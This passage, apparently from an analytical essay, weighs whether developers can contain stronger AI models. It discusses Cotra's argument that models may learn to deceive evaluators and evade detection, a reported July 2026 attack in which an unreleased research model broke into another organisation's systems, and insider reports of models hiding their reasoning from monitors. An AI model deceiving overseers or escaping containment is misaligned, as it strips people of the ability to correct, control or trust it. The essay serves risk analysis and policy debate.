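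In 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a reason to expect models to become harder to monitor. Training rewards a model for behaviour that its evaluators rate highly, so a model that understands its situation well could learn to deceive them where that earns higher ratings than honest effort. When the developer catches and penalises bad behaviour, the model may learn either to behave well or to avoid being caught, and its record would look good in both cases. Cotra was describing what would happen without specific countermeasures, so her argument is partly about how much care developers take, and it leaves open the possibility that some countermeasure could work.

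Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a more drastic conclusion. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, he said people should take the attack as a warning "to not make [AI systems] smarter", which he thought would probably require global collaboration. That would be sensible if better security could never keep up with smarter systems, but the July attack can't establish this because OpenAI had left so many available precautions unused.

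John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, offered a reason for optimism in the same article. The abilities that let a model attack computers also let it analyse threats and build defences, so stronger models might improve both attack and defence. Defenders benefit only if they can use those models, though. Hugging Face used AI to fight off the July attack, but Kahn and Forlini report that it had to turn to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because leading American models kept refusing defensive requests that looked like preparations for an attack.

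Nobody has the evidence to say whether good security would fail against the next generation of models 2% of the time or 15%. A developer could run a useful test by putting its strongest model in its best containment, telling the model to get out, and having a separate team ready to stop it. If the containment held, the result would apply only to that model, but repeated tests would show whether the margin of safety was shrinking.

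### Careless developers

Even security that always worked would protect only the developers that used it, and the world's risk depends on all the companies that exist, including careless ones. Proponents of the deflationary argument often conclude that there is little to fear because a competent company would have prevented the break-in, but this doesn't follow when other companies are careless.

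A company that is careless in one way may also be careless in others. In a hypothetical industry of two developers, the chance of no recovery is 0.1 at both. At the careful one, there is a 0.2 chance that a model attempts to escape and a 0.05 chance that security then fails. At the careless one, the figures are 0.8 and 0.35. The average chance of an attempt is 0.5 and the average chance of failure is 0.2, as in the first example. Multiplying these averages by the chance of no recovery gives a risk of 1% per developer. The actual risks are 0.1% at the careful company and 2.8% at the careless one, an average of 1.45%, and the careless company accounts for nearly 97% of the total. Industry averages can therefore understate the risk and hide how much of it comes from the careless company.

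There is little public information about the worst developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned agents used inside AI companies. A company that agrees to such an assessment is probably more careful than one that would refuse, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta's Muse Spark, broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Thousands of people who run open-weight models face no comparable assessment.

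Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay offers a partial answer. When companies compete by cutting corners on safety, regulators can make them pay for the consequences or hold them to a standard, as they did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. This worked because those industries could survive their accidents and learn from them. It would also work against serious but recoverable AI disasters. It can't be the main protection against a catastrophe that nobody survives, unless smaller incidents prompt the rules in time.

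A finding that OpenAI was negligent would therefore offer little reassurance. If an aircraft crashes because the airline skipped maintenance, the design may be sound, but passengers now have reason to worry about maintenance at other airlines. If OpenAI, one of the richest and most closely watched developers, failed to monitor a hacking test after several alerts, other developers may well do the same. The deflationary argument would be much stronger if the companies had fixed their security and then gone a year without another escape.

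### What kept the risk low at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reasons about risk similarly to the worked example, but without multiplying three numbers. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some kinds of misalignment were present. If a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, however, Anthropic thinks the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

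In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this part of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

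The reviewers relied on what Anthropic told them, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR kept all its conclusions. A company with a veto is more likely to suppress criticism than to invent it, so the veto makes the negative findings more credible, if anything.

Their conclusion gives limited support to both sides. A catastrophe was unlikely in mid-2026, as the deflationary view would predict, but not because Anthropic had good control of its models. A safe record with those models is therefore not evidence that Anthropic could control more dangerous ones. Anthropic lists a related limitation in its report, that capabilities and inclinations relevant to this risk might change suddenly as models grow.

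METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) suggests that such a change could come soon. METR had much more access this time, including a private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If models speed up the research that produces their successors, a developer that relies on their limited abilities for safety will have less time to build better safeguards.

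### Unreleased models that are hard to contain

By late November, some people working on the next models doubted that anyone could contain them. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release them.

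Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said the companies should stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most powerful models for internal use. One researcher thought that models smarter than people would eventually be able to "trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. The sources said the most advanced internal models had already shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

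These reports are the best support so far for the view that stronger models will overwhelm careful developers. They come from people with direct knowledge, some of whom are criticising their own employers. But how "difficult to contain" a model is depends on the security around it. If a model escaped from an isolated and closely watched machine, that would be strong evidence against the deflationary argument, but an escape through another forgotten connection would mainly show that companies are still making the same mistakes.

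An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. The spokesperson also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack is a clear example, because an unreleased model carried out most of it. Holding back a release prevents customers from misusing a model, but it doesn't stop the model from escaping the company's own machines.

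### Whether building a model that nobody can secure is negligent

If the strongest models defeat every reasonable precaution, any negligence lies in the decision to build them. A developer who knew beforehand that nobody could contain such a model has a poor excuse if it later pleads that containment was impossible.

The cost formula that American courts use for negligence can, in principle, apply to this decision too. The precaution is to wait, and its burden includes the developer's lost income and any delayed public benefits, such as new medicines. Suppose waiting a year would reduce the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.75% to 0.1%. That would reduce expected losses by $65 billion, so waiting would be the reasonable choice if it cost less than that. The answer depends almost entirely on the estimate of the risk, which people disagree about. A developer that honestly and carefully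 estimated the risk at one in a million would reach the opposite conclusion, and might not be negligent even if its estimate turned out to be wrong.

Even if a rival would build the same model anyway, a developer that waits removes part of the danger, because its own model would add to the risk from the rival's. Two companies that each run an independent 1% risk produce a combined risk of almost 2%, and either could roughly halve it by stopping. The developer has a stronger case for going ahead when it is more careful than its rivals and can use its model to defend against theirs. It would then have to show that it is more careful, which was difficult for either OpenAI or Anthropic after the summer of 2026.

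A company's knowledge of the risks also matters. In September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that the speed of development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", as Mills reports. Such warnings are valuable, and punishing companies for candour would discourage it. Still, a public warning from an employee makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody foresaw the problem, as do internal debates about whether to train new models at all.

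OpenAI had already set its own limit in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the policy, as quoted by Platformer, OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. For hacking, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Some AI safety experts thought the July attack met this definition.

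It is not obvious that OpenAI broke its promise. The agents found unknown flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's systems, which may not amount to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI did stop training and using the research model on July 25, after the attack. The promise is also weaker than it first appears, because a company can specify safeguards without having them in place. Even so, a limit like this is useful for judging negligence, because it records what the company thought a careful developer should do. If OpenAI found that a model had crossed the limit and carried on, it could hardly argue that no reasonable company would have stopped.

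A developer can't know exactly how hard a model will be to contain before training it, so the decision to build is a series of decisions. The developer can test the model partway through training, keep it isolated until the results are in, and only then give it tools or let it help with research. At each stage the developer learns more about whether its security will hold, and has less excuse for continuing if it won't. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted something close to this when telling Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training". A duty that began only at release would not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face.
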